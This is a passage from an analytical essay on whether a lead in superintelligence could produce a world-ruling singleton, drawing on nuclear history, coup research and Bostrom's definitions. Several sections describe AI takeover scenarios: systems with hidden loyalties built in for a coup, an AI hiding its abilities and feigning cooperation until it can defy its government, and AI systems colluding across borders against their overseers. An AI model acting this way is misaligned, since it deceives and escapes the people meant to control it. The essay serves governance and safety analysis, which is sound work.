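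An attempt to take over could still fail. Wu argues that rivals need only enough technology to resist, which usually takes less time to develop than the means to dominate. This is a good reason to doubt that the first superintelligence would rule alone, but it counts mainly against premise 3, because a leader whose rivals can still resist successfully does not yet have a decisive advantage.

### The American nuclear monopoly

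The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 to August 1949, but for most of that time it had few bombs. According to declassified American records, the stockpile held 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team needed about two days to assemble each one. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them, all from one unit in New Mexico. The bombers would have needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet cities.

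In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The officers expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a 30 to 40 percent fall in Soviet industrial capacity. The Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many people in the war against Germany, which it won. The officers did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

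*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been a decisive advantage. It estimates that using the first atomic bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, but that by 1950, when the United States had more than 100, they were about ten times cheaper to use. However, cheaper bombing would not have provided the soldiers needed to occupy a large country.

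A better argument for the same view is that the arsenal was small partly by choice. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. A government determined to conquer the Soviet Union would have kept a much larger army and spent far more on bombs and bombers. It might have built a decisive advantage before 1949, though it could not have been sure it would.

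Some prominent people did want a preventive war, including Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann. According to a comment on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, von Neumann reportedly answered anyone who proposed bombing at five o'clock with "why not one o'clock?" The commenter thinks the United States held back because killing millions of people without the excuse of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable.

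NSC 68, an American policy paper of April 1950, gave moral and military reasons against a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It argued that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, and that atomic bombing alone would probably not force the Soviet government to surrender. The paper was written after the first Soviet atomic test, but Harmon's committee had reached a similar military judgement before the test.

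American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. According to *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, a chapter in a history of nuclear strategy, the monopoly allowed the United States to put off difficult military decisions. The country had no dangerous neighbours, and its bombers seemed to offer security without another great war effort.

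The United States also considered giving up its nuclear monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the Baruch Plan to a government committee that worked with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and reported in March 1946. Bernard Baruch changed the proposal before presenting it to the United Nations in June. Under his version, no country could veto punishment of a state that broke the rules. Stalin could expect the United States and its allies to outvote him, and the Soviet Union answered with a plan that would have banned and destroyed nuclear weapons first.

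The American offer was also less generous than it looked. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had already given up whatever hope it had of international control by mid-1946. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* adds that revelations about Soviet spying had made it harder to win American public support for international control, and that the government meant to keep its monopoly for as long as it could. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the negotiations failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. If the negotiations had succeeded, a common authority would have controlled nuclear weapons, but countries would have kept their own armies and taxes.

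The United States' monopoly on atomic bombs did not stop the Soviet Union from blocking the roads and railways to West Berlin in June 1948 and keeping them closed for almost a year. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. It supplied the city by air and did not try to break the blockade by force.

On this evidence, the United States did not have a decisive advantage between 1945 and 1949. At most it had a chance to build one, and it didn't try. The case is therefore weak evidence that a country able to take over the world would choose not to. The American decision to demobilise does, however, show that a leading power may not seek every advantage it could gain.

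The case is better evidence against premise 3. A four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet made was not decisive, because the weapon was scarce and the opponent was large. If the Harmon committee was wrong and the monopoly was decisive, premise 3 would look easier to satisfy, but premise 4 would look more doubtful, since the holder had the chance and did not take it.

Both lessons come from a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome of those years. They also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, while nobody has identified a similar plateau for AI. A country with superintelligence might keep gaining power for as long as it stayed ahead, so if it declined to use its advantage early, it could still use it later.

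### American power after 1991

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the United States had no rival of similar strength, but it still could not dictate to every other country. Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite American pressure. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that American nuclear policy consistently resisted the limits that nuclear weapons place on American freedom of action, during and after the Cold War. A country with a decisive advantage would not face those limits.

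The United States also left some of its power unused. It supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, although it could have restricted trade to slow China's growth. At market exchange rates, China's output rose from about one-sixteenth of America's in 1991 to nearly two-thirds in 2024. A government that wanted permanent supremacy would probably have tried to prevent this.

Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that AI might give democracies a durable advantage and lead to an "eternal 1991". He was describing hegemony by a group of countries. The hegemony that began in 1991 weakened within a generation because other countries could grow by trading and copying. To make a new hegemony last, the democracies would have to prevent much of that catching up, which would bring them closer to forming a singleton.

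KatjaGrace suggests looking for decisive advantages at scales smaller than the world. The United States has been far stronger than Canada for more than a century and has not annexed it. It did annex Hawaii in 1898, and European states took over most of Africa between about 1880 and 1914, after steamships, quinine and machine guns had made conquest much easier. These cases suggest that strong countries often use such an advantage when doing so is easy and they have no moral objection.

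### How a few people could become the holder

A country's advantage may in practice belong to a small part of its government. KatjaGrace's guide distinguishes the number of people who build a superintelligent system from the number who control what it does. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but most were construction workers or building operators who did not decide how to use the atomic bombs they helped build.

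In another comment, KatjaGrace notes that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its bombs, any small group of Americans would have struggled to do so. The group would have depended on aircrews, officers, factory workers and a Congress willing to pay.

*AI-enabled coups*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that even dictators rely on others to maintain their power. In August 1991, Soviet officials who wanted to remove Mikhail Gorbachev sent troops into Moscow, but the commanders of an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots and AI systems trained to obey one person might have carried out the order, so AI could remove this dependence on other people.

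Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three dangers:

- The leaders of a government or company could make their whole AI workforce loyal to them personally. They could then replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system during its development. The system would appear to serve the state or its customers until that person needed it.
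- A few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Their opponents would have nothing comparable to help them respond.

Replacing many people with copies of one AI system could make a coup more likely to succeed, even if each copy is no more obedient than the person it replaces. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of ten commanders, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If ten copies of the same system replace the commanders and all respond the same way, the chance is 80 percent. This uniformity could also protect a democracy, because a system that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every unit.

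Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely people to attempt such a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, discusses three routes: a group could take over the existing armed forces, build its own force of AI-controlled weapons, or win an election and use AI to dismantle the checks on its power. The public might not recognise any single event in the last route as a coup.

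Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this, so researchers can describe the dangers much better than they can estimate their probability. A hidden loyalty would have to survive testing by people looking for it, and an army could use systems from several developers so that no one person could control them all. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best models. These measures would have to come early, because a group that already controlled the country could block them.

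Premise 4 is more likely to hold if premise 3 leads to a coup inside the leading country. A democratic government might decline to dominate its allies because voters and officials objected. A small group that had seized power illegally would already have shown that it cared little about such objections, and its AI systems would not need to be paid or persuaded. After a coup, the rest of the leading country's population would also be among the ruled.

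### Whether a company could be the holder

Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world, and his essay for Forethought describes how it might try. The company would first automate AI research before its competitors did. It could then attract investment with its better products and buy most of the world's AI chips, or it could sabotage other laboratories. For a time, its systems might do nearly all of the world's useful mental work.

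A company that held the lead would own very little of the machinery needed to make things, so its success would depend on how fast its machines could build more machines. It would have one advantage over a country, because its managers could refuse sales that would spread its technology, while a government would have to stop many separate businesses from making them.

The company would also have to keep its own government from interfering. Davidson imagines it fighting antitrust cases, lobbying hard and making officials dependent on its services. But a government has strong security reasons to act against a company whose factories could soon produce an army. In the discussion below KatjaGrace's guide, Paul Christiano thought a firm with such economic power was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start taking other people's.

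Diego Caleiro replied that a project might not need most of the world's economy, because control over a small but important part of it, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project smaller than the world's militaries. A company would probably have to act before its government understood how powerful it had become, or take part in a coup with people inside that government.

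### Losing control of the AI

Supporters of the dominance doctrine assume that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Amadori and colleagues contrast this with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect equally rapid progress but think the systems will escape control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. The two groups largely agree about premise 3 but disagree about who would hold the advantage afterwards.

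Bostrom describes how a decisive advantage could pass from a government to the AI system it built without anyone noticing. The system might hide its abilities and pretend to cooperate while it gained access to computers, money and people willing to help it. The government would still appear to have the advantage until it gave an order that conflicted with the system's goals.

People might also hand over control gradually, without a takeover. If officials accepted AI recommendations on budgets, policing and defence because the results were good, they could eventually become unable to run the country without the AI, and so unable in practice to refuse what it recommended.

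An attempted coup could make it more likely that an AI, rather than the people using it, ends up in power. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power, and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control. A system with goals of its own would then have a good opportunity to keep the power for itself. The reader adds that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, this would be some evidence that its developers had succeeded in making it obedient.

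A superintelligent system would be free of several restraints on human rulers, but its goals might not require it to govern people. If its only goal were to protect its own computers, it might disable dangerous weapons and leave the rest of society alone. If its goal were to acquire as much material and energy as possible, it might have no reason to keep people alive. Nobody can tell from its intelligence alone which goal is more likely.

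### What the holder needs after winning

A holder that defeated its present rivals militarily would also have to stop new ones from appearing. In a comment on KatjaGrace's guide, SteveG pointed out that someone could hide a small AI system for thousands of years or send one into space at nearly the speed of light. Sebastian Hagen replied that the ruling system would only need to keep watch and prevent other AIs from growing too powerful, without having to destroy them all.

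Hagen's version is easier to achieve but still requires very wide surveillance, because each software improvement would reduce the hardware a hidden project needed. Bostrom wrote that better surveillance and lie detection might help a singleton, while wider use of cryptography could make it harder to form one that relied on central control.

Distance would also make it harder to remain a singleton. Bostrom notes that a world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of the Earth. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about four light years away, so a government on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply to any order it sent there. It would have to give its distant representatives enough power to suppress a revolt but not enough to start one.

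Human rulers also die. Alexander the Great's empire split among his generals after his death in 323 BCE, although no foreign army had defeated it. A world government that changed leaders every 20 years, with a 5 percent chance of breaking up each time, would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting 200 years but only about an 8 percent chance of lasting 1,000. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the risk at each change of leader.

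The Soviet Union shows that overwhelming weapons do not prevent a state from breaking up. It had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in 1991, but they were useless against republics that wanted independence and officials who no longer wanted to defend the system. Amadori and colleagues likewise think it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could remain stable internally.

AI might solve some of these problems. Obedient AI systems do not retire, change sides or stop believing in the government, and they could monitor officials as closely as they monitor everyone else. Bostrom thinks surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could make a singleton permanently stable by preventing challenges from within.

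Someone would still have to decide whom the systems would obey after the first ruler died. If they followed a dead founder's instructions, they would eventually have to interpret those instructions in situations they didn't cover. If an AI system ruled by itself, it would face a succession whenever it built a better version, because it would have to be sure that the new version had the same goals.

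## When a group counts as a singleton

A group, rather than a single ruler, could hold the highest power in the world. It could be an alliance of democracies, a world parliament, or a population that follows one moral code. Whether such a group would be a singleton depends on how its members settle disputes and what happens when one refuses to accept the result.

### Bostrom's two definitions

In September 1998, Bostrom defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition, so that its behaviour is "constrained only by physical nature and by self-imposed standards". In 2005, he instead defined it as a single decision-making agency that can also stop internal threats and control its own domain.

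The 1998 definition covers only external rivals. An empire that ruled the whole Earth but could not put down revolts would therefore meet it, but not the 2005 definition.

Humanity as a whole is not a singleton, because its nearly 200 states do not act as one power. A term that already applied to them would be useless for describing a future change. Humanity is still a harder case, because no outsider competes with it and only nature and its own rules limit what it does. The 1998 definition excludes it only if "a power" means something that can make decisions, a condition the 2005 definition states explicitly.

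Bostrom (1998) wrote that a singleton need not be one mind and that the idea had more to do with "global efficiency". He left open what a singleton would be efficient at. Its goal might be to let everyone pursue their own goals without coercion.

Efficiency is a poor way to define a singleton, because the definition would exclude a world dictatorship that wasted most of its resources, even if nobody could challenge it. It would also make the claim that singletons prevent waste true by definition. By 2005 Bostrom had dropped efficiency from the definition, and he accepted that some singletons would devote a lot of resources to bureaucracy.

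Both definitions allow competition inside a singleton. In a football league, a small-scale example, clubs compete with each other, but the league sets the rules and can expel a club. The definitions also allow more than one singleton in the universe, provided they are too far apart ever to affect one another.

### Shared values and self-enforcing codes

Bostrom described two ways many independent agents could become a singleton without setting up a government. In the first, all sufficiently advanced people or cultures come to accept the same basic values. He wrote in 2005 that these values, together with everyone who holds them, would be an "agency" in a broad sense.

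Shared values may not be enough to make a group a singleton, however. Suppose ten doctors all want to help the same ten villages, and each chooses a village at random without talking to the others. On average, between three and four villages will get no doctor. The doctors agree about everything, but they still need a list of who goes where. The phrase "the same values" is also ambiguous, since two generals who each want to be emperor have the same ambition but fight because of it.

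Bostrom (2004) had already supplied the missing condition in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he wrote that a singleton need not be a monolith but does need some mechanism or decision procedure for solving its internal coordination problems. The doctors would meet this condition once they agreed on a list, even if nobody gave orders.

The second way is a moral code that requires its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Suppose following the code costs a person 10 percent of their income, and an outsider who dealt only with followers would lose 40 percent because of the bad terms they offer. When a quarter of the population follows the code, an outsider loses about a quarter of that 40 percent, which equals the cost of joining. Below that share people have a reason to leave, and above it they have a reason to join, so the code can spread to everyone.

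A shared code can make a group a singleton only if followers can tell who else is following it and keep to it themselves. A follower may be tempted to trade with outsiders on normal terms, so the code must also require punishment for followers who do. Bostrom added that the code must be detailed enough to coordinate behaviour towards global goals. The business calendar that nearly every country uses does not meet this requirement, because it does not allow countries to make decisions together.

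### Four tests

Bostrom's definitions and his later remarks suggest four tests for a group:

1. Does it have a procedure that settles conflicts between members?
2. Can its decisions bind every member, including the strongest?
3. Can it stop members from defecting and outsiders from challenging it?
4. Does it last?

A group can pass the second test without interfering much in people's lives, because the test is about what the group can do. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background conditions, such as basic security, and was otherwise almost undetectable. The fourth test depends largely on the third, but a group that could have survived and chose to dissolve itself was a singleton until it did.

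Existing organisations fail different tests. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding orders, but each of its five permanent members can veto them, so it fails the second test. The European Union can bind its members on many subjects through majority votes and a court. However, it fails the third test, because Britain left in 2020 and nobody tried to stop it by force.

| Case | Settles conflicts? | Binds every member? | Stops defectors and outsiders? | Lasts? | Singleton? |
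|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World republic | Yes, by votes and courts | Yes, if it is stronger than any region | Yes, if no region can secede without permission | Possibly | Yes, if it meets these conditions |
| World dictatorship | Yes, by the ruler's orders | Yes, while officials obey | Yes, while officials obey | Doubtful when the ruler dies | Yes, if it can survive succession |
| Alliance with a decisive advantage | Only if it has a voting rule or something similar | Only if it can overrule its strongest member | Outsiders yes, defectors uncertain | Until the members fall out | Not because of its advantage alone |
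| Treaty with strong enforcement | Only on subjects it covers | Yes, on those subjects | Only if its enforcers are stronger than any state | Until a threat arises that it does not cover | Usually not |
| Two superpowers in a stable bargain | By negotiation, if both agree | No | Outsiders perhaps, but not each other | Perhaps for decades | No |
| Same values but no coordination | No | No | No | The values may | No |
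| Earth with independent space colonies | On Earth at most | Not the colonies | No | Not applicable | No, while the colonies are within reach |

The alliance matters most for the argument from a national lead, because Aschenbrenner and others want a group of democracies to win. Suppose the strongest of three allies has 60 percent of their combined forces. The other two could not make it accept a vote it had lost, so in practice that country would rule. If no member had more than 40 percent, a majority could usually enforce its decisions against any one member. An alliance is therefore more likely to be a singleton as a group if its members are similarly strong or have merged their forces under one command.

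Bostrom included "a stable alliance of leading powers" in his 2004 list of possible singletons. He suggested that advanced beings might commit themselves permanently to an alliance in a way others could check, perhaps by having their minds scanned. Governments have no such method, which is why it is so hard for states to assure each other that they will keep their commitments.

Even a treaty with excellent inspectors leaves its members free to act on everything it does not mention. If a treaty covered only nuclear weapons, a state could still engineer a virus that gave it the power to overthrow the arrangement. The treaty organisation would become a singleton only if it could extend its rules to any new threat and enforce them against every state, at which point most people would call it a government.

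A bargain between two superpowers can be very stable without creating a singleton. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other for more than forty years, but each could have left any of their agreements. If two superpowers instead handed their forces to an automatic system that neither could switch off, that system would be the highest authority, even though neither had surrendered to the other.

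### Governing distant colonies

Space colonies are a difficult case because a singleton on Earth could stop being one by letting people leave. Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a strong world government would be tempted to ban interstellar colonies for this reason. An independent colony could abandon the government's rules on population or competition and eventually outcompete the society that kept them. The ban could fail if even one group got away, because that group could keep expanding.

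If each of ten million colonies has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking free from a singleton, ten will do so on average. Bostrom proposed in 2004 that a singleton could give all its colonists a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law that their descendants must share this desire. As technology improved, the checks on new colonists would become stricter, and the chance of defection would approach zero.

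That chance would have to fall very quickly. Suppose the first generation of colonies has a 1 percent chance of producing any defector, and each later generation has half the chance of the one before. The total risk stays below 2 percent forever. But if the number of colonies grows tenfold with each generation, the risk per colony has to fall to a twentieth of its previous level. Bostrom noted that a singleton could delay colonisation until it was able to reduce the risk this quickly.

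Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) presents a version of the same idea. News of an attack in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, so a distant capital could not punish the attacker in time. Every probe leaving the solar system would therefore carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", that kept a decisive advantage within the resulting colony. It would enforce a short universal code that required respect for property and banned destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. No further probe could leave without a copy of the AI.

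The scheme would probably pass all four tests without a central government. It would also make mistakes much harder to correct. If every nightwatchman had the same flaw, every colony would be in danger at once. Ten different designs would make a shared flaw less likely. But if each had a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would rise to almost 10 percent. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless someone could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

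### Whether the concept is too broad

The concept of a singleton may seem to explain very little, because it covers a dictatorship, a republic, an almost invisible machine and a moral code. Someone who learned that the world in 2500 would be a singleton would not know whether there were any people, how they lived or whether they could vote. Political science already has more informative terms for most of these arrangements.

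Bostrom replies that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately produce a result that nearly all of them would want to avoid. He thinks that species with this ability may develop very differently in the long run from species without it. The term "monopoly" is similarly broad. It can apply to a ferry company or a national post office, and although it does not describe the service, it means that customers have no other provider.

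The reply is partly circular, because a group counts as a singleton only if it can settle its conflicts. It also concerns only what a singleton could do. A dictator able to end all pollution might not care about it. The concept is still useful for asking which arrangements would have this ability, but not for predicting how they would use it.

The same breadth affects the singleton hypothesis, Bostrom's claim that a singleton will eventually form. His historical argument is that people have lived in steadily larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also cooperate through regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends in one unit. Some scholars of international relations have reached a similar conclusion without considering advanced technology. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that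 one of the most influential, Alexander Wendt, called a world government "inevitable".

The trend toward larger units is less regular than this suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because empires broke up. Growth also need not end with a single unit, since companies have grown much larger over two centuries without one owning everything. And states have often united against a common enemy, which a world government would not have.

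The hypothesis has no deadline, so it cannot be refuted while civilisation survives, however long we wait. It also covers every route to a singleton, so someone could think it 60 percent likely and still put the chance of a singleton arising from one country's lead in AI at only a few percent.

### Races that only a common authority could stop

Bostrom wants a good singleton mainly because separate powers may be unable to stop harmful races. Arms races are costly even without a war, because each side's spending cancels out the other's. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) extends the concern to developers who neglect safety in order to be first. Countries might also drop legal protections for digital minds to make their industries more competitive.

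The most extreme case is a weapon that could destroy humanity and that almost anyone could build cheaply. Bostrom and colleagues think containing it might require new and extreme forms of surveillance and cooperation. One option they mention is to favour a path of AI development that gives some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if such a danger appeared. A balance of power does not help much, because deterrence fails against a group willing to die.

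Space colonisation could produce another kind of race. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who travel to a star, build up resources there and then send out "seeds" to found new colonies. He assumed that whoever arrives first at an unclaimed star keeps it, that colonies make their own decisions, and that colonists differ enough in their values for selection to operate. If a colony launches N seeds, and on average one seed in every A survives the journey, the number of new colonies it founds is

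G = N / A.

Suppose one in 100 seeds survives. A patient colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds and founds ten new colonies. An impatient colony launches as soon as it has 100 seeds and founds only one, but sooner. If its descendants do the same, their number never grows, but they reach the empty stars first. Whenever G is above 1 at the frontier, some colonists can leave earlier or fly further and still replace themselves. This continues until G falls to 1 and only the fastest possible colonists are left at the frontier.

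In this example, frontier colonies end up spending nearly everything they have on seeds, 99 percent of which die on the way. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and moves on. Colonists who cared about building a lasting civilisation would fall behind, and the descendants of those who did not would fill the universe.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Hanson noted that he had not properly considered slower waves of colonists with different values, or property rights and other coordination between colonies. He also expected colonists to leave behind resources that take too long to exploit. Forethought is unsure how much would be wasted, because harvesting most of a star's energy quickly may not be feasible. In a later version of the argument, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

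Bostrom thought in 1998 that this race was incompatible with a singleton, because it would be wasteful on a global scale. An agreement about who owns which stars could also prevent the race, but only if someone could enforce it against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, and the enforcement was in place before the first ships left.

### Competition that changes what people value

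Competition can also change the competitors. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Assadi at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition produces even though almost nobody would have chosen it. Its historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they won the fights over territory. Within thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, though no one had decided that humanity should.

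Bostrom's 2004 paper describes how this might happen again. People who had copied their minds onto computers could hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs. The copies that did this would be cheaper to run, and they might replace the others until no conscious beings remained. In a milder scenario, everyone is still conscious, but those who spend time on music or friendship lose out to those who only work. Bostrom argued that nobody should be confident that evolution will avoid these outcomes, though he did not claim that either is likely.

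One country could tax the mindless workers and subsidise the others, but countries without the tax would grow faster. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one grows by 1 percent a year and the other by 2 percent. After 500 years the slower group is about 145 times richer than it was at the start, but it owns less than 1 percent of the total, even without any theft or war. The rest, which could have supported the lives it values, belongs to the faster group. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control this process, because it could give up some growth without losing ground to an outside competitor.

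Assadi disputes the word "only" and lists three conditions, any of which could stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. Strong coordination might count as a singleton under the four tests if the powers could bind one another permanently. A defensive advantage is a real alternative to a singleton, because a community that nobody can conquer can live inefficiently for as long as it likes.

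Defence does not fully solve the problem, because it protects what a community already has but does not give it a share of unclaimed stars. This was true of the slower group in the example, which was perfectly safe. How much this matters depends on how much living well slows a civilisation's expansion. Since no ship can exceed the speed of light, a civilisation that sent out its probes first and enjoyed itself afterwards might expand almost as fast as one that never stopped working.

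Assadi uses the three conditions to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when none of the conditions holds, it is at least as likely as all three failing. Someone who gives each condition a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 percent or more. To lower that minimum to 1 percent, they would have to give each condition a chance of about 78 percent.

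### Unequal shares

A singleton could also divide wealth and power more evenly than the winner of a race would. One problem on Bostrom's 2005 list is that a state, a small elite or an individual could use a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. An existing singleton could prevent this.

Timing matters because a country that gained a decisive advantage first might form a singleton of its own. If countries set up a shared authority before that happened, they could bargain over shares while most of them still had something to bargain with. A singleton that grew out of one country's lead would begin with the inequality that Bostrom wanted to avoid, and that inequality could shrink only if the ruling country chose to share. His case for a good singleton therefore doesn't support letting the leader in AI take over. He also warned that trying to create a singleton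 by force while others still had significant power could be harmful and dangerous.

### The case for many powers

Bostrom's main worry about singletons is that a bad one would have nothing outside it to correct it. When one state among many adopts a disastrous policy, better-run states may overtake it, and their technology and example may reach its people. Other states may intervene, and some of its people can leave. Roughly three million people left East Germany for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, an escape they would not have had under a world government.

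The economist Bryan Caplan argues that outside competition also weakens totalitarian states from within. In Econlib (2005), he described a dilemma for their rulers. If they let future leaders have contact with freer countries, those leaders may stop believing in the system, but if they prevent it, the country falls dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals. In Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He acknowledged that the figure involves guesswork. He also thought that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring this one about.

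Less extreme dangers are more likely. An essay from FEE, an American free-market foundation, ranks a loss of diversity and competition as the most likely harm of world government, followed by the loss of the chance to emigrate and then by despotism. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that voters already know too little about their national governments and would know even less about a global one. Federalism could reduce these dangers. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies, and people could then move between them. But the same authority could later close the borders or make the societies alike.

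Hanson thinks in *Beware Competent World Govt* that a world government of any existing type would probably be too incompetent to last long. He worries more about one that used futarchy, his own proposal, in which people choose the goals and use betting markets to choose the policies. If such a government aimed to preserve itself and please its residents, it might prevent any rival from arising while its population lived comfortably and shrank towards extinction.

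Defenders of a multipolar world also deny that global problems need a global government. *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems* argues that the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse gas emissions, so an agreement among them could cut emissions sharply even if other countries refused to join. But these powers have discussed the climate since the early 1990s, and world emissions have risen since then.

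The argument is strongest for problems like this, where the harm depends on everyone's combined actions and a few countries can do most of the repair. It is much weaker when one defector can cause all the harm, as with a cheap weapon that could kill everyone, because five major powers could not solve that problem by controlling only themselves.

There is a similar disagreement about space colonisation. An essay in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that it could increase the risk of human annihilation. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* answers a similar argument by Phil Torres and calls his picture of hostile colonies "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes the dangers of interplanetary war and totalitarian rule seriously and proposes federal government on and between planets.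 Such a federation would be a singleton only if it could overrule a planet that wanted to leave, but with that much power it could also become the totalitarian government he wants to prevent.

A world of many powers can still form a singleton later, but people living under a bad one may never be able to undo it. This is a good reason to wait if the dangers of competition develop slowly. It is a much weaker reason if someone is about to build a weapon that nobody can contain, or if the first independent colonists are about to leave.

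## Whether many superintelligent systems would act as one

The group that rules the world could also consist of AI systems. Premise 3 is that superintelligent systems cooperate, but it doesn't specify whether they do so with their principal, with one another, or with both. The premise would hold either if thousands of systems shared every discovery while designing a government's weapons or if they agreed to stop obeying that government.

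### Four cases of loyalty

Premise 3 depends on the case in which every system works loyally for one state. Any decisive advantage the systems produce then belongs to that state, or to whoever within it they obey. Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* explains why such a state might also outgrow its rivals. Companies tend to stop growing at a certain size because the cost of coordinating people with different interests rises faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs who might disagree, and 100 people form 4,950. Copies of one system that all served the same person would have almost none of these conflicts, so a single organisation could run a whole economy.

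Dai thinks that some countries might therefore nationalise their productive resources, put them under one AI, and outcompete countries that don't. But a rival with an equally good AI could do the same, so the lead would last only if the first country's AI were better or its rivals refused to follow.

If the systems serve rival states loyally, each state has its own team of them. The leading state gains a decisive advantage only if its team is far enough ahead to defeat the others. The teams might negotiate with each other, but they would do so for their governments.

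The systems inside one country might instead cooperate against their own government. Suppose American systems could disarm every other state, but they refuse the president's order to do so and nobody can force them. The systems would then hold the decisive advantage instead of the government, just as a single system would after a loss of control. Barnett and Scher rate loss of control as a high risk of an American national AI project.

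Finally, systems might cooperate across borders. Suppose American systems have 60 percent of the world's AI capability and Chinese systems have 40 percent. While each group obeys its own government, neither country may be able to overpower the other. If the two groups make a pact, they have all of the capability between them and might overpower both governments. Neither country would then have the advantage, and the American lead would affect only how the systems divided the gains. Such a pact could form even if the two countries were exactly level. If it also passed the tests for a singleton, the argument's conclusion would be true even though its first premise was false.

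| Whom the systems cooperate with | Who holds any decisive advantage | What the national lead decides |
|---|---|---|
| One state and each other | That state, or the people in it whom the systems obey | Whether the advantage is decisive |
| Rival states, in separate teams | The leading state, if it is far enough ahead | Whether anyone has a decisive advantage |
| Each other, against one government | The systems in that country | How far those systems are ahead of other countries |
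| Each other, across borders | The systems jointly | At most, how they divide the gains |

*analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that stories in which hundreds of millions of AI systems turn on their employers leave out how fiercely countries would compete for chips, raw materials and territory. That competition gives governments a reason to keep their systems away from foreign ones, which makes it harder for systems in different countries to join forces. But it also gives governments a reason to put systems in charge of weapons and factories before testing them properly, which makes a revolt at home more dangerous.

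### Copies and merged goals

Copying one system is the simplest way to get many that act as one, because all the copies start with the same knowledge and training. *AGIs as collectives* argues that copies which share what they learn could do more than any single copy, and that it might be useful to think of the whole collective as one AGI. The post compares them with humans, who outcompeted chimpanzees because millions of people built on each other's knowledge, not because of one brilliant person.

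Systems with different goals would need some other reason to stay together. Wei Dai's mailing-list message *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, which requires them to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with what each hides from the other. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but leaves the owners with managers and staff who have their own interests.

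Dai thought merging would suit AI systems much better than companies. Two systems could build a third to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and property to it. They would have to check the new system only once, while building it. Dai considered this much easier than proving what code an existing system is running. He concluded that any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

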